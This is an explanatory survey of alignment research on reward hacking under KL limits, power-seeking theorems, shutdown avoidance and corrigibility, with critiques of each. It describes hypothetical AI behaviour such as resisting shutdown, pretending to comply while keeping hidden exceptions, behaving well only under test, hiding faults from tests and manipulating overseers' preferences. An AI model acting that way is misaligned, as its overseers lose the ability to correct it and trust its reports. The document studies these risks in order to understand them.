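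Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, and then maximize the agent's reward. Past data cannot distinguish this from the hypothesis that people always behave normally, because the two make the same predictions until the event occurs. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write, the first hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of the second.

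The agent can wait for the event and then act on that hypothesis. If the hypothesis takes 20 extra bits to describe, this adds at most about 14 nats of divergence to the contribution from the weight of the ordinary hypothesis, however long the agent spends maximizing. In general, the theorem bounds the divergence by the combined length of short programs for the utility function, the event and one further number, plus a constant. More training data helps only by including simple events that had not happened before, and the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

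Ideal Bayesian imitation cannot be computed, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference policy. It was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy over a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because Mixtral predicted more silence once both sides had fallen silent.

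A budget of 10 nats produced a partial version of the same behaviour. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, so Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track total divergence over an episode instead of divergence per token. The experiment did not test their claim that policies close to the maximum reward are simple.

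They propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the demonstrators is among those hypotheses, a policy's divergence from the demonstrators is no larger than its divergence from the imitator. A policy kept close to the imitator then cannot do anything the demonstrators would never do. But nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator, and the policy can still often do things the demonstrators would do one time in a billion while diverging by only a fraction of a nat.

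### How much the proxy must specify

Designers could try to improve the proxy instead of limiting the policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* estimates how much information this would take, for an agent that knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper defines a catastrophe as a result below some chosen level between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's goal, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The lower baseline, which is far worse, is a capable agent perfectly optimizing a reward unrelated to the designer's goal.

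Let V† be that level, ε a small number slightly above the value of optimizing an unrelated reward, and *p* the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/*p*) · KL(Bern(V†)‖Bern(ε))

bits of information about the true goal, where Bern(*x*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *x*. The second factor reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The first arises because a particular safe outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

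If V† is 0.5 and both ε and *p* are one in a million, the bound is about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which is no obstacle. The paper reaches astronomical figures by supposing that identifying one safe outcome takes terabytes and that a designer needs to identify millions or billions of them. This depends on the theorem's assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one gives no information about another.

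A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but still treats the groups as independent. The paper argues that grouping helps little, since similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. That is plausible for small groups. But if people care about broad features, such as whether the electricity stays on, a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a good group, so the first factor would be close to 1. The theorem therefore makes a strong case against proxies that don't generalize, but a weaker one against those that do.

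The third theorem uses the exponential tilt again, now with a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies as the reference and λ = 1/β as the measure of optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and at very high λ it causes a catastrophe if the proxy has too little information. The paper proves that if the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive information budget there is a proxy within the budget and a λ between these extremes with which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

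Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that even a small error in an agent's values can cause disaster under unlimited optimization. In their railway example, an agent sets two switches. It agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains crash. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, allowing any disagreement, even about one state, allows a proxy for human values that is catastrophic when fully optimized. They stress that their proof shows only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and suggest quantilizers as one way to limit optimization.

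Maier, Maier and David (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025) argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and should therefore adopt a principled limit on optimization. Developers can still test for it as they optimize, but they will find only failures common enough to appear in tests. A disaster that a policy causes one time in 100 will probably show up within a few hundred trials. A policy that raises the chance from one in a billion to one in a million would pass almost any test, and this change adds only about six millionths of a nat to the KL divergence from the reference policy.

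## Power-seeking theorems extended beyond maximizers

Satisficers, quantilizers and KL-limited policies still use a utility function or a reward, but they optimize it less strongly than a maximizer does. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that maximizers tend to seek power. Turner later found that the proof hardly depends on maximizing, so it also covers many of these weaker optimizers.

### Optimal policies and open options

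*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies reward maximizers in finite Markov decision processes. It defines the power of a state as how well the agent can do from there on average, over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down can only stay in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

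Their theorems start with any reward function and count the versions of it that assign the same rewards to different states. If an agent maximizes its average reward over the long run and can reach at least two states where it could stay forever, then for any one of those states, at least half of the versions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is one such state, so these agents tend to avoid it. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

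Power in this sense is control over the agent's own future. Staying alive in Pac-Man, for example, preserves this power and harms nobody. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from others. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Orbits and retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that the agent's policy is optimal. It describes an agent as a decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each choice. The orbit of a parameter is the set of all its permutations.

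In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die now, or escape the ghost and end the game with a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and the resulting six utility functions make up the orbit.

A procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if permuting its parameter can move its choice from A to B. For a numerical result, the procedure needs *n* permutations that meet three conditions whenever it favours A:

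- Each permutation makes the procedure favour B instead.
- The permuted parameter is one of those under consideration.
- Two different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even from different starting points.

By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least *n* times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. To prove this, suppose *k* parameters in the orbit favour A. Each of the *n* permutations maps them to *k* different parameters that favour B. By the third condition these groups don't overlap, so at least *nk* parameters favour B.

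A Pac-Man who maximizes utility chooses death under two of the six utility functions, the ones in which death has utility 10. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns these into two functions under which he survives, and swapping the utilities of death and the apple gives two more. He therefore survives under four of the six.

The theorem also answers a question from the earlier paper, which proved only that at least half of each orbit favours the larger set of options. If the agent maximizes average reward, and going right gives Pac-Man 500 times as many final states as going left, then at least 500 times as many reward functions in each orbit favour going right as going left.

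### Any choice based on expected utility

An appendix to the paper proves the result for every procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. Such a procedure ignores everything about an outcome except its utility, so if two outcomes swap utilities, their probabilities of being chosen also swap. The result therefore covers agents that minimize utility, agents that take the best of a few random options, and satisficers that pick at random from everything above their threshold.

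The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives if he is a maximizer, a satisficer with a threshold of 5, or a quantilizer given a strong bias towards death (explained below).

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Satisficer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
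| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The satisficer strictly favours survival under two utility functions, is tied between survival and death under four, and never favours death. This agrees with the theorem, which ignores ties. Turner and Tadepalli get the same numbers with a threshold of 3, although they mistakenly state in their caption that two thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival.

Averaged over the whole orbit, the satisficer and the maximizer both survive two thirds of the time, although the satisficer's many ties may make it look safer. Each outcome has each utility equally often, and neither procedure distinguishes between outcomes in any other way, so by symmetry each outcome gets an average probability of one third.

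The same reasoning applies to the shutdown button. Suppose an agent can either shut down or prevent the press and bring about any one of 99 other outcomes. Any procedure that always chooses something, and chooses only by utility, will accept shutdown 1% of the time on average over each orbit. Settling for a good enough outcome changes which goals lead to shutdown, but not this average.

The theorem requires more than B having more options than A. B must contain *n* copies of A, meaning that relabelling the outcomes can turn A into *n* different parts of B while leaving the full set of options unchanged. Suppose that going left still means certain death, but going right offers two gambles: a 70% chance of the cherry and 30% of the apple, or the reverse. Let the utilities be 10, 9 and 0. If death is worth 9, the better gamble is worth 7, so a maximizer chooses death. It also chooses death when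 death is worth 10, and these two cases cover four of the six permutations of the utilities. Going right offers twice as many options, but the theorem doesn't apply because no relabelling turns a certainty into a gamble. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in the environment can make this kind of condition hard to satisfy, which is a limitation because few actions outside games have certain results.

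### When the base distribution is not uniform

The covered procedures include quantilizers, but Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for them only when the base distribution is uniform. They conjecture that it also holds whenever every option in B is at least as likely under the base distribution as every option in A. Neither the proof nor the conjecture covers a base distribution that strongly favours A.

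The quantilizer in the table has *q* = 0.5 and a base distribution that gives death a probability of 0.8 and each fruit 0.1. If death ranks first, it fills the entire top half of the distribution, so Pac-Man dies with probability 1. If death ranks second, the better fruit fills 0.1 of the top 0.5 and death fills the other 0.4, so he dies with probability 0.8. Even if death ranks last, the fruits fill only 0.2 of the top 0.5, so he dies with probability 0.6. Death is more likely than not under all six utility functions, so no permutation can retarget the quantilizer.

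The protection comes from the base distribution. With the same *q* and a uniform base distribution, the quantilizer favours survival under four of the six utility functions, as the maximizer does. The protection also weakens as *q* falls. With the biased base distribution, the quantilizer favours survival under two utility functions once *q* is below 0.4, and under four once it is below 0.2.

Dying is usually bad in Pac-Man, but a bias towards being off is useful in the button example. People in that example prevent the press only 1 time in 1,000, so unless *q* is below 0.002, no permutation of the utilities can make a quantilizer more likely to prevent the press than to leave the button alone.

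A KL penalty gives similar but weaker protection. The theorem covers the exponential tilt with a uniform reference policy, under the name Boltzmann rationality. With the human reference policy from the button example, the tilted policy favours prevention only when its reward is higher by more than about 6.9β. If rewards never differ by more than that, retargeting between these two actions is impossible.

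Designers can also undo the protection by discarding failed attempts and sampling again. Suppose people complete the task in 1 of every 100 attempts, and prevent the press in a tenth of their successes and none of their failures. Prevention then occurs in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. If the designers discard the failures, the effective base distribution contains only successes, a tenth of which involve preventing the press. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may then prevent it every time.

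Another way to avoid the theorems is to use a decision procedure that responds to something other than utilities. The paper's example is a stubborn Pac-Man who always dies, which is a useless way to play. But an agent could apply a stubborn rule to shutdown requests and choose everything else by expected utility. That would block retargeting at the moment of the request, though the agent's earlier choices might still prevent the request from arriving.

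### Better learners

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the argument to training. Here the decision procedure is a learning algorithm, its parameter is the reward function, and its choice is the trained policy's behaviour. In a simple case, a learner tries five actions with fixed rewards over 100 trials. If it explores at random a fifth of the time, the chance that it never tries the best action is at most 0.6%. After training, it therefore chooses almost exactly as a maximizer would, and changing the rewards retargets it just as easily.

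Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They analyse the game on paper and do not train agents on it.

Suppose an agent maximizes a reward that depends on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. It can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying, so far more permutations of the reward favour leaving. People don't write reward functions screen by screen, so suppose instead that the reward gives each kind of item a positive weight. The first room contains only a key. An agent that can explore the whole level will stay there only if the key has a higher weight than each of the other three items. Swapping the key's weight with any one of theirs makes the agent leave, so at least three times as many weightings favour leaving as favour staying.

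DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too little to be retargeted in this way. It scored zero on this game. It never picked up the key, so it never received a reward for any item, and no choice of weights could have taught it to leave the first room. Go-Explore, which explores the game thoroughly, probably can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable in general, since part of what makes an algorithm useful is that people can train it for many different tasks.

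That is plausible as a claim about the range of behaviour an algorithm can produce, but it doesn't imply that better algorithms make power-seeking more likely in the agents people train. An algorithm that responds well to reward also gives designers a better chance of getting the behaviour they want, including accepting shutdown.

The theorem's prediction also depends on what the permutations swap. The player has five actions on the first move in Montezuma's Revenge. If the parameter assigns rewards directly to actions, at least four times as many permutations favour the other actions as favour going down the ladder, so when going down is the only way to stay alive, the theorem predicts a tendency towards death. Turner and Tadepalli regard procedures that are retargetable only over actions as less worrying, but also less useful, than those retargetable over final outcomes.

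### How likely each goal is

All these results count the goals in an orbit equally, but neither designers nor training select goals by shuffling utilities. Suppose that training gives Pac-Man each of the two utility functions favouring death with probability 0.45, and each of the other four with probability 0.025. Four of the six utility functions in the orbit still favour survival, but he dies 90% of the time.

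A designer can aim for an unusual goal and get it. For example, a game that lasts up to 1,000 steps could have 1,000 possible reward functions, each rewarding the agent for quitting at a different step. Of these, 990 reward quitting after step 10, but the designer can still train an agent to quit at step 10 by using the reward function for that step.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

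Turner later raised a more basic concern. As Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote, he argued in 2022 that reward shapes a network during training, but the trained network doesn't necessarily seek it. He has since said that the earlier paper very strongly assumed the opposite, and that its focus on optimal policies is a red herring for alignment. He still thinks the later theorems are informative about agents that choose by outcomes, such as how many diamonds they will get. Applying the theorems to training requires evidence that permuting the rewards also permutes what the trained agent does. Developers can test this in simulated environments.

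A defender can do without the assumption that all goals in an orbit are equally likely. Suppose each permuted goal is at least 1/*c* times as likely to come out of training as the goal it was made from. Repeating the count with probabilities gives

P(the agent favours B) ≥ (*n*/*c*) · P(the agent favours A).

If *n* is 1,000 and *c* is 10, the agent is at least 100 times as likely to favour B as A. If *c* is 10,000, the bound implies only that B is at least a tenth as likely as A, which gives no reason for concern. Designers who train an agent to accept shutdown are trying to make *c* large. The theorem predicts that their agent will favour staying on only if *c* is still smaller than *n*, the number of ways in which staying on could be useful.

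### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, bring training into the theorem by considering only the goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. In one of their examples, an agent playing the video game CoinRun learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end are both goals that fit this training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

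In their theorem, the agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It cannot return from there to any state it visited in training, so permuting the rewards of the states it can still reach does not affect how well a goal fits the training data.

Suppose that shutting down is optimal under some compatible goal, and that we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. A patient agent then prefers to carry on, because it gets the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. If it takes three steps to reach the state and the agent can then stay there, it is patient enough when its discount factor is above about 0.62. Each such state allows another swap, so with *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, setting ties aside, which means nine states are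 enough for 90%.

The proof also requires that no reward is negative. If every state had a negative reward, an agent might well prefer to take one loss and stop, and the swap would not change that preference.

Krakovna and Kramar convert a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list this as one of their simplifying assumptions. It amounts to setting *c* to 1 in the bound above.

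The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He imagines someone coming across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. The three bad options hardly reduce the chance that a decent person walks away, because experience with other people's property carries over to albino snakes. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A system that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour a new one too. He adds that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that situations like theirs are common or would involve a catastrophe.

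This seems right as a criticism of the uniform distribution, and CoinRun supports it. If every compatible goal had been equally likely, we would have had no reason to expect the agent to run to the end of the level in particular. It did so because it had learned something simple in training that carried over.

But the goal that carried over was the wrong one, and a defender can use this. An agent might accept shutdown throughout training because it respects the request, or because no request interfered with a task it cared about. Agents of these two kinds would behave differently if a request arrived in the middle of an important task. A defender could permute the weights of features that training never separated, rather than the rewards of individual states, much as in the analysis of items in Montezuma's Revenge. There would be far fewer permutations, but each would produce a goal that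 a network could more plausibly learn.

Thorstad grants that current training may provide little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that more experience of both could improve safety. But he objects that the theorem adds no significant evidence that agents would resist shutdown when it mattered. Such evidence would have to come from studying how trained systems generalize.

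The wider dispute is about instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as power, are useful for a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of the claim establishes a version strong enough to show that AI agents would disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments provide only limited support, but partly defends the claim. It argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. The bound with *n* and *c* suggests one reason. Staying on for another hour may open up only a few more outcomes, and careful training could outweigh their effect. Control over nearly everything would open up so many that even a very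 strong bias towards accepting shutdown might not be enough.

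## Corrigibility as a disposition with a basin of attraction

The power-seeking theorems are about agents that choose actions by their outcomes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents that instead choose each action by what their overseer would think of it. In *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay with the same title as the paper by Soares and colleagues, he argues that such an agent would accept correction without a mechanism designed specifically to make it do so. He also argues that designers don't have to build the agent exactly right, because one that is nearly corrigible will help them fix its remaining flaws.

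Christiano uses the word "corrigible" to cover much more than accepting shutdown. A corrigible agent in his sense helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of their resources.

### Acting as the overseer would approve

Christiano calls an agent act-based if it acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent's own behaviour. One version, the approval-directed agent, predicts how happy the overseer would be if it took each available action, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating.

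In the button example, suppose the overseer would rate the default action 8 out of 10 and either preventing or causing a press 1. The agent takes the default action. If the programmers then press the button, the overseer would rate shutting down far above carrying on, so the agent shuts down. Nobody has to find the right payoff for shutdown. The ratings also leave a wide margin for error, since the agent's prediction of each rating could be off by 3 points and the default would still rate highest. This margin need not shrink as manipulation gets easier, because people object to manipulation however easy it is.

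The robot in the off-switch game lets people switch it off because their decision is evidence about what they value. An act-based agent shuts down simply because the overseer wants it to. It can do this even if it is quite wrong about human values in general, as long as it can predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine off. Christiano thinks this is easy to predict.

An approval-directed agent violates several premises of the shutdown theorems. Thornley's First Theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind having tried to manipulate its shutdown button, but this agent ranks such attempts low because its overseer does. The Third Theorem applies to patient agents, but this agent never accepts a lower rating now to get a higher one later. It can still do work whose benefits come slowly, because the overseer can approve of an action for its long-run effects. Of the five desiderata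 that Soares and colleagues listed, only the last no longer applies, since the agent has no separate task utility to maximize. It does the task because the overseer wants it done, and it meets the other four desiderata if the overseer wants those too.

However, the agent still picks the action with the highest predicted rating. If it chooses among thousands of actions, it may pick one it has badly overrated, just as strong selection on a reward model favours outputs that the model overrates. Christiano answers that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a plan that does, so an agent clever enough to deceive its overseer should also be able to predict the overseer's objection. That seems plausible for plans the agent picks because they deceive. It is less clear for a plan that looks good for other reasons and happens to cut the wire to the button, since the agent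 may not think to ask what the overseer would say about cutting it.

Christiano adds that his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training. For other situations he suggests adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make the agent misbehave and train it on them. He grants that learned corrigibility can't protect people from a failure in the learning itself.

### Why a near miss might be enough

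An agent could also be corrigible as a means to an end. For example, it might share its overseer's long-term values and accept correction because doing so usually serves those values. Christiano thinks this is fragile because even a slight difference between the agent's values and the overseer's gives each a reason to stop the other from getting its way, and the agent stops cooperating.

The same thing can happen over generations of machines. Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a mistake in those preferences gets passed on. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it has only a rough idea of those preferences, it knows the overseer would want that idea to become more accurate.

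For example, suppose an AI follows instructions only if people ask politely. Its owners can fix this by politely asking it to become an AI that follows all instructions. Christiano argues that a neighbourhood of imperfect designs can be corrected in this way, and calls it a basin of attraction, a region of starting points from which a process of change leads to the same end state. He compares developing corrigible AI to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small misstep doesn't matter.

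Christiano says this picture is simplified. Some changes that look small would still take an agent out of the ravine, so designers must make those changes unlikely. He also puts the chance at only about 50–50 that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that plays an important role in analysing AI systems.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, adopted the basin argument but not Christiano's method for reaching the basin. In *0. CAST* (2024), the overview of a proposal called Corrigibility As Singular Target, he argues that developers shouldn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences. Suppose the AI overestimates how much people care about happiness. It has some reason not to report this, because its designers would then correct it, which would leave people worse off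 by its own mistaken standard.

Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to give its principal, the person or group in charge of it, the power to find and fix its flaws. Harms thinks this one goal explains why a corrigible agent would obey, avoid large side effects, be open about its reasoning and accept shutdown.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives examples of what this involves. In one, an agent finds the refrigerator door open. Its principal may have wanted it open, but cold food can easily be warmed up later and spoiled food can't be saved, so the agent closes the door and tells the principal. In another, the principal orders an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, but the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because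 the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's control.

They also count it as a failure if the agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Harms accepts that a corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse, and would entrust a very powerful one only to wise representatives. This vulnerability is a serious drawback, and it follows from giving the agent no values of its own with which to resist a bad principal.

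Harms insists on a single goal because an agent will protect most goals it has. An agent that wants 60% paperclips and 40% staples won't give up its interest in staples, even while it is making only paperclips. Similarly, an agent trained to be both corrigible and ethical may defend whatever crude version of ethics it has learned. Under CAST, the principal can instead tell the agent to be helpful and harmless to its users, and can withdraw that instruction later.

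Harms also expected a basin of attraction, because a largely corrigible agent would let its principal make it more corrigible. But an agent that was only slightly corrigible might remove its corrigibility to protect its other goals, so the basin has an edge, and Harms didn't know where it was. He also noted that an agent learning to be competent learns to protect itself from interference, and may come to resist interference by its principal too. In 2024 he couldn't say whether this effect would be stronger than the pull toward corrigibility.

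Potham and Harms propose experiments to help answer this. Researchers would train language models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be corrigible and nothing else, then check whether the models stayed corrigible through further training and long periods of operation. They would also test whether a model drops its earlier instructions when its principal issues conflicting ones. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet.

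### Does the distance keep shrinking?

The basin claim is easier to test if we state it as a process. Let *d*_n be an agent's distance from full corrigibility after *n* corrections. In a basin of the simplest kind, every agent that starts close enough satisfies

*d*_(n+1) ≤ *c* · *d*_n

for some fixed *c* below 1. With *c* = 1/2, ten corrections reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

For this to happen, somebody must notice what is wrong, the agent must allow the repair, and the repair must remove more error than it adds. Christiano and Harms mainly argue for the second condition. An agent that wants correction will also help with the other two, but its help may not be enough. If every correction halves the distance but adds a new error of 0.01, the distance levels off at 0.02. That may be good enough, depending on the effects of the remaining errors.

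Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that the process of repairing an agent will stall because people won't notice the most important faults. Suppose an agent has 100 faults, 10 of which never show up in tests. Each round of repairs halves the number of detectable faults but leaves those 10 in place.

| Rounds of repair | Faults that tests can reveal | Faults that tests can't reveal | Total |
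|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 7 | fewer than 1 | 10 | 11 |

The first round removes 45% of the faults, and the seventh removes only about 6% of those that remain. By then the tests find almost no faults, so the developers have no information to guide further repairs. An agent more eager for correction might reach this point in fewer rounds, but it would still end up with 10 faults.

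Repairs can also hide faults. The easiest way to get rid of bad behaviour in a neural network is to train against examples of it. As Gillen points out, developers then can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the network to pass the test. If one in five repairs only hid the fault, 18 of the 90 detectable faults would remain along with the 10 hidden ones, and the tests would detect none of these 28.

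Gillen compares the developers to engineers who must build a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only on a lake. They will soon find and fix leaks, drag and loading problems. But the ship has to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. No lake test can show whether it will, so the engineers have to estimate the force of the waves, work out how strong each part must be, and allow for salt, collisions and human error. Most of the difficulty is in understanding how the ocean differs from the lake.

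An AI could behave perfectly in early tests and still have faults that appear only later, perhaps after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen illustrates such faults with human psychology. A person may have a desire that he never notices until he has the means to fulfil it. He may follow habits that please his teachers until he examines them and decides they are pointless. Or he may seek the approval of an imagined mentor, and find it easier to win arguments with this mentor as he gets cleverer.

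### Replies to the ship analogy

Defenders of current methods can argue that better testing and interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) will at least catch more faults. Gillen agrees that every fault caught helps. But he thinks the benefit soon levels off, and that before developers commit to this approach, they should estimate how much risk it will leave.

Developers could also move the AI to independent research gradually, testing and retraining it throughout. Gillen has two doubts about this. If a highly capable AI discovers along the way that it would rather not be corrigible, it may recognize when it is being tested and behave well. And if the developers do see a problem, they may only train the AI to stop showing it.

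The AI's written reasoning might give earlier warnings. Gillen expects this to be of limited help too, because an AI can't write about a conflict it hasn't yet discovered. He adds that language models already plan ahead to some extent before producing each word, so a future model might consider the consequences of writing a thought down. He imagines developers finding ambiguous signs of trouble, retraining the model until the signs disappear, and then giving it more freedom.

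A commenter on Gillen's essay asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, where the AI runs into a problem and reports it while it still wants help. In the table, this would move a fault from the hidden column to the detectable one. Gillen granted that this could happen. For instance, an AI that defers to its overseer only where the overseer knows more might notice that it is catching up and say so. But he thought most such changes would be abrupt, because an agent that examines a habit usually decides at once whether to keep it. The commenter replied that people often lose their religion in stages, with many doubts along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison, with the developers as the pastor trying to catch the doubts in time, and agreed that this can sometimes work.

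The basin argument seems most likely to hold in this middle ground. If each hidden fault had a 30% chance of surfacing safely in each round, an average of about 0.8 of the 10 would remain hidden after seven rounds. If the faults surface only when the AI is already powerful and no longer wants help, all 10 stay hidden until it is too late to fix them.

Gillen thinks the iterative route is nearly guaranteed to fail. He reached this view by imagining designs that would pass every test and then go wrong, and he acknowledges that looking for such designs could make him overestimate the risk. When a commenter asked whether he was assuming the AI had no underlying corrigible motivation, he replied that this was closer to a conclusion than an assumption, because the tests leave so much about the design undetermined.

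That is a counting argument like Krakovna and Kramar's, and Thorstad's objection to theirs also applies here. Harms relies on corrigibility being a simple disposition that training favours and that carries over to new situations. But the CoinRun agent also learned a simple disposition that was the wrong one.

Gillen does describe one way the iterative approach could end well. The engineers, or the AIs helping them, might realise they can't find and fix problems well enough. They could then push for a pause while researchers develop systems whose beliefs and desires people can read directly.

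### Drift that the agent doesn't correct

Gillen's 10 faults are present from the start, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, worries about faults that appear as an agent learns and thinks. A basin of attraction would have to bring a partly corrigible agent closer to full corrigibility and keep a fully corrigible agent there, and Byrnes doubts it would do the latter.

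He illustrates this with an AI that adopts its supervisor's attitudes to people and things because this helps it do what she wants. It learns how much she cares about her best friend and comes to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt her friend. The thought horrifies it, so it makes a small exception to its rule of always helping her. The exception will probably never matter, but the AI is no longer corrigible. If the supervisor tells it to always obey her, it has a reason to pretend to comply while keeping the exception.

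An AI that did whatever its supervisor wanted except cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs might seem more than 99.9% corrigible, because frogs hardly ever come up. Yet, unlike the demand for politeness, this exception would lead the AI to resist the last 0.1% of the correction. The distance *d* must therefore measure how much an agent would resist further correction rather than how often it disobeys.

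Byrnes knows of no way to write an exact measure of corrigibility. A corrigible agent and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons, so both would get the same score in any ordinary training. If developers had an exact measure, they could train the AI to increase its corrigibility, and Byrnes would accept that the AI would become corrigible and stay so. Without one, the AI has to monitor itself, and learning may change its idea of corrigibility, its wish to be corrigible, or its ability to notice either change.

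In a discussion with Byrnes, Rohin Shah replied that an incorrect belief can spoil the pursuit of any goal, so that possibility is no special reason for pessimism about corrigibility. He regarded keeping one's goals stable as a skill that improves with intelligence. Byrnes agreed that the problem is general, but pointed out that an AI may become dangerous before it becomes clever enough to keep its goals from drifting.

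Shah's reply shows that drift isn't a reason to choose a different goal, since other goals would drift too. But it doesn't show that corrigible agents reliably stay corrigible. Byrnes suggests that something outside the learning process may have to check for drift, such as a fixed subsystem or a saved earlier copy of the AI that can reverse changes. Hudson similarly builds a requirement about successors into the goal, so that corrigibility passes to new agents by construction.

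### Whose preferences are at the bottom?

An AI that talks to its overseer can change the overseer's preferences, which we have so far treated as a fixed point for the AI to move towards. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top.

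A good valet would choose a representative selection of photos. But if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also likes flattery, should the valet choose photos with that in mind, or coax him into admitting it? If the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, almost anything the valet teaches him will shape what he comes to value.

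Forbidding methods such as threats and lies wouldn't prevent manipulation by an AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong concludes that designers must define strong corrigibility by its outcome, which means comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with some ideal. The AI would then have to work out most of what people truly value, and he asks why it shouldn't simply pursue those values. He still thinks weaker forms of corrigibility are useful while people develop something better.

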